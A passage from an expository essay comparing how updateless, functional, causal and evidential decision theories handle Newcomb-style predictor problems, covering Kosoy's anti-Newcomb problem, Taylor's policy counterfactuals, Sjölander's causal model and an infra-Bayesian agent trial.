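| Take one | Take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $0 | $10,010 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 | $11,000 |

UDT selects the second policy. A UDT player who sees the million leaves the $1,000, and one unlucky enough to see an empty box takes the $1,000.

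Once an EDT player has seen the contents, her choice gives her no further evidence about them, so she takes both boxes whatever she saw. A CDT player also takes both, because she treats the contents as fixed whether or not she can see them. EDT and CDT therefore agree when the contents are visible, although they disagree in the standard problem.

| | On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff before looking |
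|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| CDT | Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| UDT | Take one | Take both | $990,010 |

Dai's original rule is enough here. If the program's output for an empty box is to take both boxes, a player who chooses only her output for a full box, without updating, compares the second policy with the fourth, so she also leaves the $1,000. UDT differs from the other two theories in this case because its calculation still includes the empty box after the player has seen a full one.

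EDT and CDT players could do better if they chose a policy in advance, but a CDT player would have to choose before the predictor examines her. She would then choose the same policy as a UDT player, because her choice would help to cause the forecast. If she chose after the forecast but before looking, she would treat the contents as fixed and choose to take both boxes whatever she sees. An EDT player would choose the UDT policy at either time, because her choice of policy is evidence about the forecast until she sees the contents.

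Soares and Fallenstein use a blackmail case to make the same point about CDT. A researcher plans to demand $100 million from an agent by threatening to release a computer virus that would cost it $150 million, but will make the threat only if confident that the agent will pay. If an agent that chooses its policy by causal effects can still influence the researcher's prediction, it will choose to refuse and never receive the threat. If the researcher instead made the prediction from an old copy of the agent's source code, the agent will treat the copy's behaviour as fixed and pay. A UDT agent refuses in both cases because, when it considers refusing, it supposes that the copy refuses too.

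Soares and Fallenstein suggest that a player might ignore what she plainly sees because she acts as if she can't tell whether her observation is real or part of the predictor's reasoning. When the second box is full, the world program calls agent("full") once for the forecast and once for the choice, so the input doesn't distinguish the two calls. If the agent returned "take both" on that input, the second box would be empty.

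That explanation works best for a player who might really be a simulation. Suppose instead that the predictor used a questionnaire, and that she is certain she is standing in front of a real million. Taking the extra $1,000 can't remove the million. A UDT player still leaves the $1,000, because her utility function covers every run of the world program, including the runs in which she would have found the box empty. Dai's formula assumes that she cares about those other runs. Someone who cares only about the run she is in has no reason to leave the $1,000, so she can accept all the arithmetic in the table and still take both boxes.

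## What is replaced: the act, the output, the policy or the source code

Causal and updateless decision theorists can both tell a player to imagine her program replaced by one that makes the choice she is considering. They mean different things by it. Soares's CDT player puts a constant function in her own place and leaves the predictor's copy of her program alone, while Dai's UDT player supposes that her program gives a new answer wherever it runs. At least five different suppositions fit the same description:

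- The player's act changes and nothing before it does. This is CDT, with the constant function standing in for the act.
- Her decision function returns a different output, wherever anything computes it. This is TDT and FDT, and Dai's UDT is similar, since he lets the supposition affect any program whose output is logically tied to hers.
- Every call to her exact program returns a constant. This is the shortcut that a reader suggested to Slepnev. A program with different text keeps its old output, even if it always agrees with hers.
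- She has different source code, and whatever her old code caused changes accordingly. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher, thinks people should understand FDT in this way. Schwarz's suggestion that the player suppose she is a different kind of agent is close to it.
- She follows a different policy, and so must have different source code. Jessica Taylor, who has worked on the theory of agents, proposed this in 2020.

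Casper starts with a program and asks what would happen to an agent who ran it, whereas Taylor starts with what the player would do and asks which program she would turn out to have.

### Act, innards and output

Anna Salamon distinguishes three possible replacements in *Decision theory* (2009), a post about using Judea Pearl's causal graphs to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. She admits that someone still has to translate the English "if" into a list of variables to set, because the graphs don't do this.

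When the "if" is about a choice, she finds three plausible variables to set: the agent's act, its innards (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions) and the output of its algorithm. CDT sets the act, and TDT sets the output. A player who sets the innards takes one box, as a TDT player does, reasoning that if the innards were of the one-boxing sort, the predictor would have discovered this when it scanned the player's brain.

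Setting one's innards and setting one's output can lead to different choices when neither player can scan the other. Salamon imagines a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the exchange of tokens, against an agent called Clippy. Clippy can't examine the player, and nothing inside her has any physical effect on it, but she thinks it very likely that Clippy's choice comes from the same algorithm as hers. She cooperates if she treats her choice as setting her algorithm's output, but not if she treats it as setting her innards, because cooperative innards would not cause Clippy to cooperate.

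One reader asked how both variables would look in the same graph. Another suggested an arrow from the algorithm to the innards and one from the innards to the act. With a brain-scanning predictor and Clippy added, the graph is

```
output of the algorithm -> player's innards -> player's act
                           player's innards -> brain scan -> forecast
output of the algorithm -> Clippy's innards -> Clippy's act
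```

Setting the agent's innards changes its act and the forecast, but it also cuts the arrow from the algorithm to those innards, so Clippy's act stays the same. Setting the algorithm's output changes the agent's act, the forecast and Clippy's act.

When a player is a program, its source code is its innards, so Casper's supposition belongs with Salamon's second variable. Her scheme has no separate category for the shortcut that replaces calls to one exact program. Like FDT, the shortcut changes outputs, but it identifies the affected processes by their source code.

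Some of Salamon's readers disliked the abstract algorithm. One preferred to compare two physical processes directly, as we recognise that two plants are similar without supposing that both are instances of an ideal plant. He pointed out that we often can't tell whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs. In fact, no general method can decide this for every pair of programs. This favours the shortcut of comparing source code, since anyone can check whether two texts are identical. But a player who uses the shortcut will overlook a predictor that runs a rewritten version of her code.

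### Four predictors

How much these differences matter depends on what the predictor does. Consider four predictors who never make a mistake, so that the payoffs are exact:

- The copier runs a copy of the player's program and fills the opaque box if the copy one-boxes.
- The translator rewrites her program in another programming language, without changing any of its answers, and fills the box if the rewritten program one-boxes.
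- The reader runs nothing. It fills the box if the text of her program contains the comment "blue", a note that has no effect on what the program does.
- The substitute-tester runs a fixed UDT program in the player's place, whoever she is, and fills the box if that program one-boxes.

The table gives the choice and payoff for a player who knows the predictor's rule. It assumes that the substitute-tester's program is the same as the player's only if she is the UDT agent in the second row.

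| What the player supposes is different | Copier | Translator | Reader | Substitute-tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 with the comment, $1,000 without | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |
| Her function's output | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 with the comment, $1,000 without | One box, $1,000,000 |
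| Calls to her exact program | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 with the comment, $1,000 without | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |
| Her source code | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 with the comment, $1,000 without | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |
| Her policy, and so her source code | One box, $1,000,000 | One box, $1,000,000 | Both boxes, $1,001,000 with the comment, $1,000 without | Both boxes, $1,001,000 |

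With the copier, only the CDT player takes both boxes. The result for a player who supposes different source code depends on when the supposed change happens. In the table, the change happens before the predictor makes the copy. If she instead supposes that someone swaps her program afterwards, the copy is still of her old program, and she takes both boxes for the same reason as the CDT player.

The shortcut fails once the translator has rewritten the program. Let b be the amount that the rewritten program's answer puts in the opaque box. If the player replaces her own program with a constant but leaves the rewritten one unchanged, one-boxing pays b and two-boxing pays b + $1,000, so she takes both boxes. The rewritten program also two-boxes, so b is zero and she gets $1,000. Slepnev's proof search avoids this loss if the agent can prove that the two programs always give the same answer.

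The Clippy case can also be posed with boxes. Suppose that nobody translated the player's program, but a stranger happened to write an equivalent one. An FDT player who knows this still takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A player who imagines having different source code switches to taking both boxes and gets $1,000, because the stranger's program would have been the same whatever hers was.

The case of the reader resembles "Discrimination" in *Problematic Problems for TDT*, in which the opaque box is empty if the player runs TDT and full otherwise. In both cases the player's choice makes no difference to the contents, so she takes both boxes under every supposition. A player who compares source codes also learns that the best program to have would be a two-boxing one with the comment. But if her own program lacks the comment, she cannot change that now.

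Taylor's supposition gives the table's verdict only if having the comment is unrelated to taking one box. Suppose the comment appears in 60% of the one-boxing programs the player might have had and 40% of the two-boxing ones. One-boxing then seems worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. She takes one box, and leaves with nothing if her actual program lacks the comment. Taylor noted that the proposal resembles the smoking lesion in this way and would probably have a lot in common with EDT.

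### The anti-Newcomb problem

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, posed the problem with the substitute-tester in 2015 and called it the UDT anti-Newcomb problem. To a UDT player, it looks just like Newcomb's problem. The player finds her own program inside the predictor, supposes that it gives the same answer there as it does when she chooses, and takes one box for $1,000,000. A CDT player treats the contents of the boxes as fixed, takes both and gets $1,001,000.

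Kosoy objects that a player following UDT would abandon it if she could rewrite herself before the game, because a two-boxing program that differed from the simulated one would earn another $1,000. Kosoy doesn't conclude that CDT is right.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* had already described almost the same situation for timeless decision theory. Its predictor announces that it has simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem, including the announcement. The TDT player takes one box. Everyone else works out that the simulated agent did the same, and takes both. If the clear box held just under $1,000,000, the others would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

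A second example in the post gives TDT a larger disadvantage. The player may take one of ten boxes, only one of which holds $1,000,000. The predictor has put the money in the box that a simulated TDT agent was least likely to take, choosing the lowest number if there was a tie. Whatever the TDT agent does, there is at least one box that it takes with a probability of 10% or less. Its best plan is to make all ten equally likely, so the money goes into box 1 and the agent has a 10% chance of finding it. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1. As the number of boxes grows, the TDT agent's chance of finding the money approaches zero.

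The player can avoid the problem by noticing that she is not the simulated agent. A reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* imagined two TDT programs, Alice and Bob, that are identical except for a comment containing the program's name. The predictor reveals that it simulated Alice. Alice can't distinguish herself from the simulation, so she takes one box. Bob sees that his source code differs from Alice's, predicts that she will take one box, and takes both.

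The reader thought Bob could still cooperate with Alice in a prisoner's dilemma, even though she is a different program. When they play each other, each faces a program identical to its own except for the name in the comment, so their situations are symmetrical and they cooperate. Someone asked why Bob should treat the same code as equivalent to his own in one game and not in the other. The answer was that Alice's code has a different input in each game. The simulated Alice is considering a simulation of Alice in the boxes game, but she is considering Bob in the prisoner's dilemma.

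FDT can express this distinction because its node stands for a function's output on a particular input. Alice and Bob can compute the same function and still give different answers to different inputs. But Bob needs to know that the inputs differ. If the predictor says only that it simulated some agent running TDT, either program might be the simulated one, and both should take one box.

Replies to *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out two drawbacks of this solution. If slightly different versions of TDT can prove that their decisions are unconnected, each may end up cooperating only with exact copies of itself. Each version would also still do worse than the others when the predictor simulated that particular version.

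### Reasoning from the builder's position

Kosoy traces the problem to how a UDT agent locates itself in the world. Through a technique called quining, the agent's program contains a description of its own text, and the agent counts anything that runs this text as itself. She thinks this is too little information. Someone who builds a robot knows where it is and has no obvious reason to let it confuse itself with another machine running the same code. She proposes telling the agent where it came from.

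She calls the builder the precursor and the program it produces the successor. The precursor could be a programmer, or an earlier version of the agent that is about to rewrite itself. The change to UDT is then small:

```
UDT:      find the policy f with the highest expected payoff,
          supposing that this program follows f
builder:  find the policy f with the highest expected payoff,
          supposing that the program the builder produces follows f
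```

In the anti-Newcomb problem, the predictor will run its UDT program regardless of what the builder produces. A successor that follows the second rule therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. In the original problem, the predictor runs what the builder produced, so the same rule recommends taking one box. An agent can also apply the rule without access to its own source code, which Kosoy considers an advantage because humans don't seem to have access to theirs.

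The builder rule needs a repair. Suppose the predictor simulates an agent that follows this rule. The successor doesn't know for certain what the builder produces, and with enough computing power it may suspect that the product also follows the rule. If it then supposes that the builder's product takes one box, this is evidence that the rule recommends one-boxing and that the simulated agent takes one box too. The successor might therefore take one box, although Kosoy thinks it should take two.

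To prevent this, Kosoy has the successor suppose that the builder produced a lookup table, which lists an answer for every possible input. A table doesn't reason, so its answers are not evidence about how an agent in a simulation would reason. Soares's constant function removes evidence from the act in the same way, but Kosoy's repair applies earlier, when the builder is deciding what to make. A full table would be astronomically large for any realistic agent, so she then replaces it with ordinary programs and limits on computing time.

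Kosoy considers a predictor that fills the boxes by simulating an agent that follows the correct decision theory, which she calls XDT, whatever it turns out to be. She argues that, from the builder's position, the predictor will run XDT no matter what the successor is like. If XDT takes both boxes, the opaque box is empty, and a successor that took only that box would just lose the $1,000. So it may be rational to build an XDT agent even though it will get only $1,000. A UDT agent would also take both boxes against this predictor. Not everyone was persuaded that the correct theory should take both boxes in this case.

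| Theory the predictor simulates | Payoff to a player who follows that theory | Payoff to a CDT player |
|---|---|---|
| UDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| XDT | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A reader objected that an XDT player could have won $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. Her decision is the same as the simulated one, so if XDT took one box, the opaque box would be full. Kosoy replied that one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The reader gave the strong reply that these figures already assume that XDT two-boxes. Kosoy's XDT never does worse than another player given the same boxes, but it achieves this by leaving no player more than $1,000 to win. The XDT player's builder treats XDT's verdict as fixed, much as a CDT player treats the contents of the box as fixed.

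One reader worried that, under this remedy, agents who identify themselves by their origin would no longer cooperate with copies of themselves. Kosoy answered that two agents would still cooperate if their builders were in symmetrical positions, because supposing something about what one builder produces would also determine what the other produces. They would not cooperate if their programs matched by coincidence, and she thinks they shouldn't. A builder who follows UDT would not choose to build a UDT agent in that case.

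Dai connected this with an old puzzle about UDT. Suppose most agents in the universe follow UDT and therefore cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma with an agent picked at random. Humans don't follow UDT yet, so they might do better to build an agent that defects against the others. Dai concluded that under Kosoy's proposal, the choice would depend on how strongly the agent thinks its human designer's decisions correlate with those of the other agent's designer.

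He also pointed out that a successor with more computing power than its builder could simulate the builder and find out exactly which program the builder produces. To evaluate any other policy, the successor would have to suppose something it knew to be false, which he had hoped a decision theory could avoid. Kosoy suggested that the successor should estimate payoffs using only as much computation as its builder had, and use its remaining computation to consider more policies. This would keep the successor uncertain, but only by making it ignore something it could easily discover.

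### Singling out an algorithm

Other readers of Kosoy's post doubted that the anti-Newcomb problem revealed any fault in UDT, because one can design a problem to punish any decision algorithm. One reader imagined a world in which a proton beam destroys any machine that starts to run a certain algorithm. The algorithm does badly there, but that is no evidence of how well it makes decisions.

Kosoy's answer uses a distinction from Yudkowsky's paper on TDT. In a decision-determined problem, the payoff depends only on what the agent decides or would decide. A problem with the proton beam isn't decision-determined, because the beam destroys the machine whatever the machine would have decided. "Discrimination" isn't decision-determined either. According to Kosoy, the anti-Newcomb problem is decision-determined, because anyone who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000 and anyone who takes one gets $1,000,000.

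The players may not all face the same problem, even though the stated payoffs are the same for everyone. As a reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* pointed out, the TDT player is the only one who can't rule out being in the simulation. The other players know they aren't in it, and she lacks that information only because she runs TDT.

Another reader of *Problematic Problems for TDT* proposed a version that favours nobody in this way. The predictor tosses a fair coin, then simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. It fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes one box. The CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,000 on heads and $1,001,000 on tails, an average of $501,000. The TDT player takes one box and gets nothing on heads and $1,000,000 on tails, an average of $500,000. If TDT agents also took both boxes, each player would get $1,000.

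A defender of TDT replied that the CDT player is still making a mistake. If CDT recommended one-boxing, its followers would find a full box whichever way the coin landed and would average $1,000,000. One-boxing raises a theory's own average by $499,000 whatever the other theory does, but it also benefits the other theory's followers. A CDT player would reply that her present choice does not determine what CDT recommends.

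Kosoy also described a decision-determined problem that is much closer to the proton beam. The predictor simulates XDT and fines the player if she makes the same decision as the simulation. Any deterministic version of XDT pays the fine every time. Kosoy proposed that XDT choose at random, with equal probabilities. If there are ten options, every player has a 10% chance of matching the simulated choice, whatever her theory, so no theory does better than XDT.

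A critic pointed out that a predictor could also forecast the probabilities and penalise a particular set of them. Kosoy agreed that one could combine the two kinds of problem. The predictor could run the player many times to measure how often each choice occurs, do the same with XDT, and penalise a close match. Kosoy proposed that the builder give the agent a secret string of random bits, which all the agent's copies share but the predictor can't read. The critic said this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. Kosoy replied that the remaining class of problems is still much wider than the one CDT handles, and includes Newcomb's problem.

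She therefore wants a theory that does as well as possible in some large and reasonable class of problems, and does not claim that one could do best in every possible world. The secret bits show how much she has to exclude from that class.

### If the policy were different, the code would be too

Taylor's proposal deals with a problem that arises even without a predictor. A robot discovers that its source code is a program A. It could take action X or action Y, and it takes X. Later, it simulates A with the same observations and gets X again. To say that it could have taken Y, the robot seems to need a possible world in which A returns Y. But A returns X as a matter of logic, so no such world exists. Supposing that A returns Y is a logical counterfactual of the kind that FDT relies on.

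Taylor thinks the robot was wrong to assume that what it had seen so far could depend only on its earlier actions. If it had taken Y after seeing that its code was A, it would have had a different policy. A given program can't generate two policies, so its source code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would never have seen that its code was A. Under Taylor's proposal, which program an agent finds when it inspects itself depends on its whole policy, including what it would do after the inspection.

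Taylor's proposal would make the chicken rule unnecessary. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that accepts the proposal believes it would have a different program if it took the $10. It can therefore prove something about its actual program and still consider what would happen if it acted differently.

The proposal must specify which other program the agent would have had. One reader suggested the smallest change, a program identical to A except that it returns Y in this one situation. Under this rule, a player facing the predictor who looks for a comment would keep her comment, or her lack of one, and would safely take both boxes. Taylor accepted this as one specific version of the idea but warned that inserting special cases into the code could be a stupid way to make the supposition, and that an agent that did this might do badly on some problems.

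Taylor accepts that supposing the robot had different code means supposing a different past. If its code were B, its programmers would have written B, and something earlier would have caused them to. Eventually the difference has to come from different starting conditions, different random events or different laws of physics. CDT forbids supposing a different past in this way, but Taylor's supposition doesn't require a program to return something other than what it does return.

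Demski thought that these differences in the past could make the agent choose badly. Suppose it has faced the 5-and-10 problem many times, with $10 always on the left and $5 always on the right. To consider going right, it has to imagine having a program that would go right even after all this experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where the path on the right usually pays $100. The agent would then go right and get $5. In effect, it would be choosing the world it would most like to discover it lived in.

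Taylor replied that logical counterfactuals are no less strange. If an agent went right in these circumstances, going right might maximise its utility, the agent might be maximising something else, or it might not be maximising anything. Supposing that a perfect maximiser's own code returns "right" means choosing the first explanation, which is the hardest to believe. Demski found the idea more plausible afterwards but still expected it to run into the problem he had described. His example shows that an agent can get terrible advice from a consistent supposition. Taylor acknowledged that the theory was not yet worked out.

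A player would face a further difficulty if the substitute-tester ran her own program. Taylor's proposal implies that if she took both boxes, her program would have been different, but the tester would still have run the original. That might persuade her to take both boxes. But the tester is in fact running her program, which has followed the same reasoning, so she would find the opaque box empty and get $1,000, as Kosoy's XDT player did.

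### Whether agents choose their source code

A reader commenting on Soares's post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* preferred CDT because its agents choose acts, whereas TDT and UDT agents seem to choose their own source code. He wrote that choosing source code did not match his experience of choosing and looked circular, since the code would have to do the choosing.

A defender of the newer theories replied that their agents choose only their strategy, not their source code. The theories make the same assumptions about free will as CDT and differ only in how they calculate what would happen if an agent acted otherwise. The reader wasn't satisfied and asked how this differs from choosing the code, if an agent cooperates because it knows that another agent with the same code will do the same. The defender answered that the agent's code already exists. Running it produces the decision,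 and the other agent makes the same decision because it runs the same code. Choosing consists of the code running and comparing the options.

Another commenter developed the point using four statements about two such agents: "I was programmed to cooperate", "the other agent was programmed to cooperate", "I will cooperate" and "we will both cooperate". Each agent knows that all four are true or all four are false. Making the third true therefore seems to mean making all of them true, including the two about the past. So either an agent can choose facts about the past, or it can't really choose whether to cooperate.

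A later defence of FDT, written in reply to Casper, accepts the first alternative in a restricted sense. Suppose a player learns that she will receive $1,000,000 if the state of the universe a minute ago logically implied that she would now raise her hand. Someone else will pay her $1,000 to keep her hand down. An FDT player raises her hand. She believes she controls whether the earlier state had that implication, because it depends on the result of her current reasoning. But she doesn't believe she has changed the past, and her algorithm is the same before and after. A CDT player keeps her hand down and takes the $1,000.

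This is a consistent position, but because it keeps the player's code fixed, it leaves FDT dependent on logical counterfactuals.

Casper thinks decision theory is about what kind of source code to run, and that talk of choices misleads people because an accurate predictor leaves no room for unpredictable free will. He describes FDT as using CDT to choose the source code that will play a game like Newcomb's. The code causes both the prediction and the act, so nothing travels backwards in time. He thinks "meta-causal" would have been a better name for the theory than "functional".

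He also redefines subjunctive dependence to fit, so that a prediction depends on the agent to the extent that it relies on a correlation that the choice of source code couldn't break. Suppose 99% of brown-eyed people take one box and 99% of blue-eyed people take both, and the predictor looks only at eye colour. A programmer could give a brown-eyed agent two-boxing code without changing its eyes, so the prediction doesn't depend on the agent, and the agent should take both boxes. But if a predictor infers a player's code from her behaviour in earlier games, the prediction does depend on her, even if the predictor doesn't run anything like her program.

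Casper's account gives the right answers for predictors who got their information from the player's code. But it disagrees with FDT about the stranger who happened to write an equivalent program, since choosing different code for the player would not change what the stranger wrote.

Readers of Casper's post also asked who does the selecting. If the player's present code selects her new code, something must have selected the present code too, and so on. One reply was that she only settles how her code behaves and doesn't choose the code itself, as defenders of TDT and UDT had argued under Soares's post. Another objection was that FDT should apply to humans, who have no control over their source code. Casper answered that people can acquire new habits and ways of thinking.

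A builder, or a player who has time to rewrite herself, can use Casper's question directly. A player whose code is already running can only work out which code would have been best and imitate it, which is sometimes a bad idea. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only for a player whose entire program is the single line "take the opaque box". That program would be the best to have, because it gets $1,000,000 and no other program can get more than $1,000. A player with a longer program who copies its choice takes only the opaque box, which is empty, and gets nothing.

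## Whether the decision procedure belongs in the world model

A player who imagines having a different program, or the same program with a different output, needs somewhere in her world model to put that program. Many models have no place for it. They treat the act as a free input, which has effects but no causes:

```
forecast -> opaque box -> payoff
act -> payoff
```

Other models contain a variable for the player's decision procedure, which influences both the act and the forecast:

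```
decision procedure -> act -> payoff
decision procedure -> forecast -> opaque box -> payoff
```

In the first graph nothing connects the act with the forecast, so the act is no evidence about what is in the box. Conditioning on the act then gives the same result as intervening on it, and even an EDT player takes both boxes. In the second graph, the choice depends on what the player does with the model:

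| Model | How the player evaluates an option | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Act is a free input | Conditions on the act | Both boxes |
| Act is a free input | Intervenes on the act | Both boxes |
| Procedure included | Conditions on the act | One box |
| Procedure included | Intervenes on the act | Both boxes |
| Procedure included | Intervenes on the procedure | One box |

Leaving the procedure out guarantees two-boxing, but putting it in does not guarantee one-boxing.

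### The case for including it

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that CDT does poorly because a CDT agent has no model of its own decision function, so it can't tell when someone else's act comes from a function correlated with its own. It treats itself as outside the environment, whereas an FDT agent includes its decision process in the causal graph.

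This diagnosis doesn't fit Topper's own diagrams. The graph he gives a CDT player for Newcomb's problem has a variable for her disposition, with arrows to her act and to the prediction, and he says its values could be all possible decision functions. So she does model her decision function, and she takes both boxes because she cuts the arrow from her disposition to her act. Topper admits something similar about two copies playing a prisoner's dilemma. Even if a CDT agent represented the function that both copies run, it would cut its own act off from that function and hold the other copy's act fixed. A causalist can therefore accept the larger graph and still take both boxes.

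The larger graph can still express things that the smaller one can't. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the graph makes the opponent's act depend on the output of the agent's algorithm and on a random variable, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. A model with two unconnected acts can't represent the 80% chance that they match, so defecting is always worth 1 more than cooperating.

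The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that causal decision theorists should take one box. An ordinary causal model of a decision leaves out how the act comes about. Spohn's "reflexive" models also include the decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the act. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast responds to the decision situation, which therefore causes both the act and the contents of the opaque box. A player who evaluates her options from the decision situation has a causal reason to take one box.

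A two-boxer will ask when the decision situation arose. In Neal's version of the problem, the predictor fills the boxes before the player begins to deliberate. If the decision situation includes her deliberation, the arrow from it to the forecast runs backwards in time. If it is some earlier state of hers, the arrow is unobjectionable, but by the time she chooses, she can't change either that state or what is in the box. FDT avoids this dilemma because a function's output doesn't occur at a particular time, but it then has to rely on logical counterfactuals.

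### Setting the theory for everyone

Arvid Sjölander of the Karolinska Institute published a detailed model of the second kind in June 2026, in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. His variable D records which decision theory a player follows. Another variable, M, contains her subjective model of the situation, and G covers everything else that the predictor uses, such as her age, sex and education. A is 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and Y is 1 if the predictor expects her to take both and 0 otherwise. With x in the clear box and a possible prize of z in the opaque one, the structure is

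```
D depends on G
M depends on G and D
Y depends on G and D
A depends on G, D and M
payoff = x × A + z × (1 − Y)
```

The first four variables and G each also have a random term. An individual player is one set of values for these terms.

There is no arrow from A to Y, because the forecast comes before the act, and none from Y to A, because the player doesn't know the forecast. The important arrow, from D to Y, allows for a predictor who picks up signs that a decision theory leaves on the people who follow it, perhaps in their eye movements, body language or neural activity. If someone changed a player's theory, this predictor could notice and adjust the forecast. A predictor who went only by age, sex and education would make the same forecast as before.

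Sjölander then takes the point of view of a policy-maker who can influence how people make decisions, for example through education. His measure of a theory d is the average payoff if D were set to d for everyone:

```
E(U(d)) = x × P(A = 1 if D were set to d)
          + z × (1 − P(Y = 1 if D were set to d))
```

He assumes that the players' subjective models are correct wherever their theories rely on them, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT players to take one box. CDT players take both. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains each player x and costs her z × Δ on average. CDT therefore beats EDT if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the standard numbers.

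| Effect of the theory on the forecast, Δ | CDT's average payoff minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.0005 | $500 |
| 0.001 | $0 |
| 0.98 | −$979,000 |

In the last row, the predictor expects two-boxing from 99% of CDT players and 1% of EDT players.

An EDT player also uses the ratio x/z to decide whether to one-box, but she compares it with a correlation between act and forecast, whereas Δ is a causal effect. Suppose the predictor looks only at education, and educated people in the present population mostly follow CDT. Act and forecast could then be strongly correlated, so EDT players would one-box. But Δ would be zero, so the policy-maker should teach everyone CDT.

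Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory (PDT). He defines CDT and EDT in terms of average payoffs in the population, while a PDT agent maximises the payoff she herself would get. If smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest, all well-informed CDT agents would smoke, but well-informed PDT agents would smoke only if it benefited them. He proves that no theory has a higher average payoff than PDT if the agents' models are correct and a theory affects payoffs only through acts. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from D to Y violates the second condition, so the proof doesn't apply.

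PDT players take both boxes. (Sjölander names "CDT or EDT" as the theories that lead to two-boxing, but his equation has CDT and PDT, and he then says that EDT players take one box.) Sjölander assumes that the predictor treats theories alike if they always recommend the same act, so PDT does exactly as well as CDT. PDT also needs more information than Newcomb's problem provides. A player with a correct personal model knows what each act would pay her, and therefore whether the opaque box is full.

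A theory that sometimes recommends two-boxing at random could do slightly better than any of these. If its followers take both boxes with probability p, and the predictor expects two-boxing with probability p², the best value of p on the standard numbers is 0.0005, which yields an average of $1,000,000.25. Nozick's predictor prevents this by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random.

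A CDT player still takes both boxes when D is in the model, because she evaluates her options by setting A. The policy-maker sets D and, in the last row of the table, would prefer her to take one box. They can disagree in this way even if they agree about every arrow in the graph. Including the procedure in the model therefore lets us ask the policy-maker's question, but does not show that a player about to choose should ask it too.

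### A trial with a learning agent

For a computer experiment in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent whose model does not include a decision theory or a single act as the cause of the forecast. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of uncertainty that Kosoy helped develop for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. Where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

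In their Newcomb trial, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent chooses a policy of one-boxing with some probability p. The predictor reads this policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability p × (2r − 1) + (1 − r), where r is its accuracy. At r = 1, the forecast follows the policy exactly. At r = 0.5, it is a coin toss. The expected payoff is

```
10 × [p × (2r − 1) + (1 − r)] + (1 − p)
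```

This increases with p if 10 × (2r − 1) is greater than 1, so one-boxing is best when r exceeds 0.55. This is the same condition as Sjölander's, since 2r − 1 is the effect of the policy on the forecast and 0.1 is the ratio of the two prizes. In runs averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy, taking one box when r was above 0.55 and both when it was below.

The agent has a list of candidate policies and a model that gives the expected payoff of each, taking into account the policy's effect on the forecast. It has no model of how it compares them. The policy is a free input, like the act in the first of the two graphs, except that it has an arrow to the forecast. This suggests that an agent can one-box without modelling its own reasoning, as long as its model connects the forecast to something it treats itself as choosing.

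Aryal and colleagues say that their agent chooses well "for the correct reason", while an EDT agent one-boxes without understanding the causal structure. But the programmers built that structure into their agent's world model, along with all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and the agent learns nothing during the trial. It also faces none of the uncertainty that calls for worst-case reasoning, so simply calculating each policy's expected payoff would have given the same results. The trial shows that the software works as intended on a problem already modelled correctly. It is not evidence that such an agent could discover that a predictor was reading its policy.

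### Knowing what one will do

An agent whose world model includes its own decision procedure may be able to work out what the procedure will return. Suppose a player becomes certain in this way that she will take one box. Her probability for taking both is then zero, which leaves P(full | two-box) undefined under the usual definition of conditional probability, as Fusco (2023) notes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. An EDT player then can't assign a value to two-boxing, so she can't conclude that one-boxing is better.

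The same gap appears in populations. If Sjölander's policy-maker made everyone follow EDT, nobody would take both boxes. Sjölander notices "a touch of circularity", since the players' acts depend on averages that seem to presuppose those acts. He answers that each player's model exists before she acts and helps cause her act, and that the facts may then turn out to match the model. This gets the order of causes right, but if nobody two-boxes, no fact about the population makes one estimate of the payoff from two-boxing more accurate than another.

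CDT players avoid the difficulty because setting a variable does not involve dividing by its probability. An EDT player could avoid it by always giving each act a small chance. But if that chance comes from malfunctions, she will judge the acts she doesn't expect to perform by what happens when she malfunctions. This is why the agent who feared cosmic rays took $1 instead of $100.

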